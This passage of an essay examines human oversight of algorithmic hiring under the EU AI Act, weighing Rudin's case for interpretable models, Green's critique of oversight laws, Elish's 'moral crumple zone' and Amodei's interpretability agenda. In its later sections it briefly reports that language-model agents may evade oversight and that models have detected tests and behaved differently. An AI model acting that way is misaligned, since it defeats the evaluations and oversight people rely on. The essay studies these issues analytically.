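The main objection to excluding such a system is that it could harm more people than it protects. Suppose an opaque model misjudges 50 of 1,000 applicants and published rules misjudge 80. If the model were banned, 30 more applicants would be misjudged, and knowing how the rules led to the wrong result would be little comfort to them.

Keeping out a system that nobody can follow could make some decisions worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) is critical of such systems, but it cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Excluding a model may also return the decision to a tired recruiter, whose thinking nobody can observe directly either.

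Rudin can answer that her rule excludes a black box only where an interpretable model is equally good, so it would not apply to this example. The objection defeats only a complete ban. She also said in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box. But that was before companies used large language models to read CVs, and her experience is in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

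A second reply is that people can correct errors they can see. The published rules misjudged 80 people. If at least 31 of them noticed the mistake and got it corrected, the rules would leave fewer errors than the opaque model, assuming that nobody could correct an opaque score. But 31 is nearly 40% of those misjudged, and most rejected applicants probably never write back.

In recruitment, an employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them. It doesn't know how many of the 950 rejected applicants would have done the job well, so neither side can simply look up which system is more accurate. Rudin's weaker proposal would help, because the specialist company would at least have to test its software against a simple scoring rule and publish both results.

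### Accountability without understanding

Nobody expects a pilot to be able to explain every line of the flight software. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reports that US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and that courts have consistently upheld this. Doctors prescribe some medicines because trials have shown what they do, even though nobody fully knows how they work. On this view, the two articles serve a purpose even when nobody understands the model, because they stop an employer from saying that the computer decided.

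Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three claims in the literature about how human oversight makes AI fairer: overseers can correct bias and errors, they can bring empathy and attention to a person's circumstances, and oversight makes a person responsible, since an AI system cannot be legally liable. The paper concludes that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice. The claim about responsibility is the only one that could still hold if overseers rarely caught mistakes. Górski's preference for justifications over technical explanations also fits this claim, since an employer can give good grounds for a rejection without knowing how a model works.

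Other people have tested the tools that pilots and doctors use for their intended purpose, which weakens the comparison. Regulators certify aircraft, and medicines go through trials before doctors may prescribe them. But the specialist company assesses its own software, and its customers may know nothing about its error rate. An employer that takes responsibility for Ana's score is then promising to answer for something it cannot judge.

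The reply is that an employer that must pay for discrimination, even if it did not understand its software, has a reason to test the software first or buy a different product. This can work even if nobody ever interprets the model, but it fails if nobody detects the harm. A small penalty for women's names cannot be detected from any single rejection, so somebody has to collect figures for many applicants.

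It also matters who is accountable. The aviation rule makes one person in the cockpit responsible, whereas Articles 26 and 86 put their duties on the deployer. Ana can therefore hold the company to account without pursuing the recruiter, although within the company the recruiter is the easiest person to blame.

### Oversight as a cover for bad systems

Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, she argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

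One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbus aircraft, and neither pilot at the controls could feel what the other was doing. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

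The certification rules help explain why the pilots got the blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot had not failed, so only the pilots were left to blame. Article 14 could have a similar effect. If the specialist company shows that the recruiter could have overridden any score, its software complies, and the wrongful rejection looks like her mistake. But she did not choose the software, the number of applications or the time she had for them.

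Elish draws on a small number of accidents, and she writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. She also describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The operators could not see the fault on their screens, and the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer rather than the operators.

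Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that the research supported none of these approaches. Organisations can avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. People with real discretion tend to override good advice and accept bad advice. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

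He concludes that oversight policies fail to help and also do harm, because they make people feel safe about systems that governments should not use. Austria's public employment service praised its new algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

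Green also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin judgment on COMPAS. The court allowed judges to use the tool because it could improve sentencing, but upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without it. There is no reason to use COMPAS if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the court's reassurance that the sentence would have been the same is false. The employer's letter to Ana has the same flaw because it presents the software as useful and the recruiter as the one who really decides.

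Such a letter may work, because people are more likely to trust an AI system if they hear that a human is involved, according to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025). An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that human involvement in the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, often risks giving only the appearance of oversight. A fluent paragraph of reasons could have a similar effect on Ana, who is less likely to complain if she believes that a recruiter considered her project experience and found it thin.

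#### Would people be better off without the duties?

It is hard to show that oversight rules cause organisations to adopt bad systems. Employers were already buying recruitment software before Article 14 applied, so many would presumably use it without the duty. In Green's examples, officials cite human review when they defend a system, but the examples do not show that they would otherwise have dropped it. Without the duty, Ana would lose the few protections that work, such as the employer's obligation to give somebody the authority to reverse a rejection. The EDPS notes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard, partly because individuals may not know that a machine is assessing them.

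Green largely accepts this. He rejects both banning all algorithms and letting them run alone. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all, show by experiment that staff can oversee it, and get approval from the public or an elected body. The experiments would start with lay people in a laboratory, continue with the staff who will use the system, and lead to monitoring in practice. Green wants everyone to assume that oversight does not work until there is evidence that it does.

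How much the algorithm may do would then depend on how reliable it is for the task and how much individual judgement the decision needs:

| | Decision needs little judgement | Decision needs a lot of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

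Checking whether applicants hold a required certificate belongs on the left. Judging whether Ana's career suits the job belongs on the right, so even a very good model would only assist the recruiter, and only after tests had shown that it improved her decisions. Under this scheme, the employer could not let the score reject 950 people.

Green wrote about governments, though he thinks much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A private employer has no elected body to approve its software, and the provider's assessment does not cover how the recruiter works with that software. The tests are also hard to design. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that ordinary compliance testing cannot easily deal with a requirement such as effective oversight.

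His scheme also does not solve every problem he raises. He thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, are unjust even if the system is accurate and the overseers are excellent. Good oversight of such a system would make it harder to oppose.

### Effort belongs in testing and interpretability

Some people who work on AI safety have a different complaint. Articles 14 and 86 assume that a person can judge a system's output, one case or one system at a time, and they think the gap in competence that Rost describes undermines this assumption. Green describes how organisations adopt an automated system because it outperforms people, then ask the same people to control its quality, which is harder than the original job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that reviewers lose their skills over time. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI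 gets less practice in noticing strategic omissions.

A recruiter who makes a mistake can learn from it when filling later vacancies, but if a system can cause harm on a very large scale, there may be no opportunity to learn from its first serious failure. Telling such a system to obey its overseer is not enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that instructions alone cannot establish that an agent built on a language model will not evade oversight, because the tendency to do so comes from its training.

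Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the best-known argument for putting the effort into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes a race between understanding AI and making it more powerful. He expected systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how they work. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned that superhuman AI would damage civilisation without quick and intelligent intervention.

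Amodei wants researchers to develop something like a medical scan for AI models, which would reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei would "bet strongly" that a sophisticated scan of very advanced AI will be possible within five to ten years. Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts, or "features", inside one medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

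Amodei writes about AI in general, not about Articles 14 and 86. He does not want the law to require these scans yet, because it is unclear what companies should have to do. He proposes that companies publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He also supports a modest limit on AI development in a competitor country, through controls on exporting AI chips to China, which he hopes would give interpretability research another year or two.

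His company, Anthropic, sells models that nobody can fully explain, so a rule like Rudin's could exclude them from some markets. He says openly that Anthropic will try to profit from interpretability in industries where customers value explanations, and he urges competitors who don't want that to invest in interpretability themselves. Export controls would also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors. These interests don't make him wrong, but his preference for light rules is not that of a neutral expert.

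He observes that the law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, which keeps opaque models out. This is also an argument for legal duties, because the requirement is one reason customers would pay for interpretability. If any plausible paragraph counted as an explanation under Article 86, companies would have less reason to fund the research he calls for.

#### Two articles for a different problem

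The main reply to this criticism is that the legislators wrote Articles 14 and 86 for harms such as an unfair rejection, not to control extremely capable AI. Other parts of the Act cover the larger dangers. Chapter V, which started to apply in August 2025, regulates developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's first draft did not contain these rules, and the Council and the Parliament proposed adding them (*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, 2026).

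Chapter V has two levels. All developers owe documentation and duties on copyright, apart from the exemption for some open models. Developers of models with systemic risk owe more. These are models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those recorded in the most advanced models. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for accountability in applications of language models, lists the additional duties:

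- evaluating the model;
- adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- reporting serious incidents;
- protecting the model against cyberattacks.

If one of these models scored Ana, its developer would have these duties, separately from those of the specialist company and the employer.

This reply rebuts the claim that the Act relies on individual rights to control advanced AI, but it does not fully answer the worry about capability. Chapter V's additional duties are mostly tests, and Rost cites research in which models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. None of these duties requires anyone to understand why a model does what it does, so Amodei could reasonably say that the Act leaves the central problem unsolved at both levels.

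The two articles also probably do not take much effort away from safety research. The employer that has to answer Ana would not otherwise be studying the insides of language models. Regulators are more likely to face a trade-off, because the AI Office supervises the most capable models as well as some high-risk systems, and the same few technical experts may have to work on both. But the work can overlap, because tests of whether a career gap lowers Ana's score are similar in kind to tests for other unwanted behaviour.

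### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about facts, and research could narrow them:

- **How much accuracy an interpretable system loses.** Rudin's evidence covers tables of data. For CVs, the specialist company could compare both kinds of system with recruiters' blind judgements of the same applications. If the two did equally well, her rule would exclude the opaque one.
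- **Whether reviewers can improve a system's results.** This depends on error rates, as the break-even calculation showed. Someone who believes in accountability and someone who agrees with Green should be able to accept the same experiment.
- **Whether oversight rules lead organisations to use systems they would otherwise reject.** Green's position needs this to be true at least some of the time, and his examples do not establish it.
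- **How soon interpretability will help.** Amodei's target date is close, but the tools for reading a model's activations that Karvonen and colleagues tested in 2026 did not help to explain particular outputs.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. If the opaque model misjudged 30 fewer applicants, a supporter of exclusion could still say that each applicant is owed reasons they can check and contest, and someone who counts only wrong results would disagree. Green draws on the view that justice to an individual requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context, and a better model would not remove that requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14 may itself reflect a choice of this kind.

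Who should bear the burden of proof is partly a question of values too. Green would make the organisation prove that oversight works before it uses a system, which delays useful systems. Supporters of accountability would let it start and pay for the harm afterwards, which means some applicants are harmed before anyone finds out that a system is bad. The choice depends on how one weighs the delay against the harm, and the applicants who could be harmed are rarely present when an employer buys its software.

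Amodei and the others disagree mostly about priorities. He could accept that Ana deserves an explanation and still think a small chance of catastrophe matters more than many unfair rejections. Others might accept his estimate of the danger and still say it is no reason to treat Ana unfairly in the meantime.
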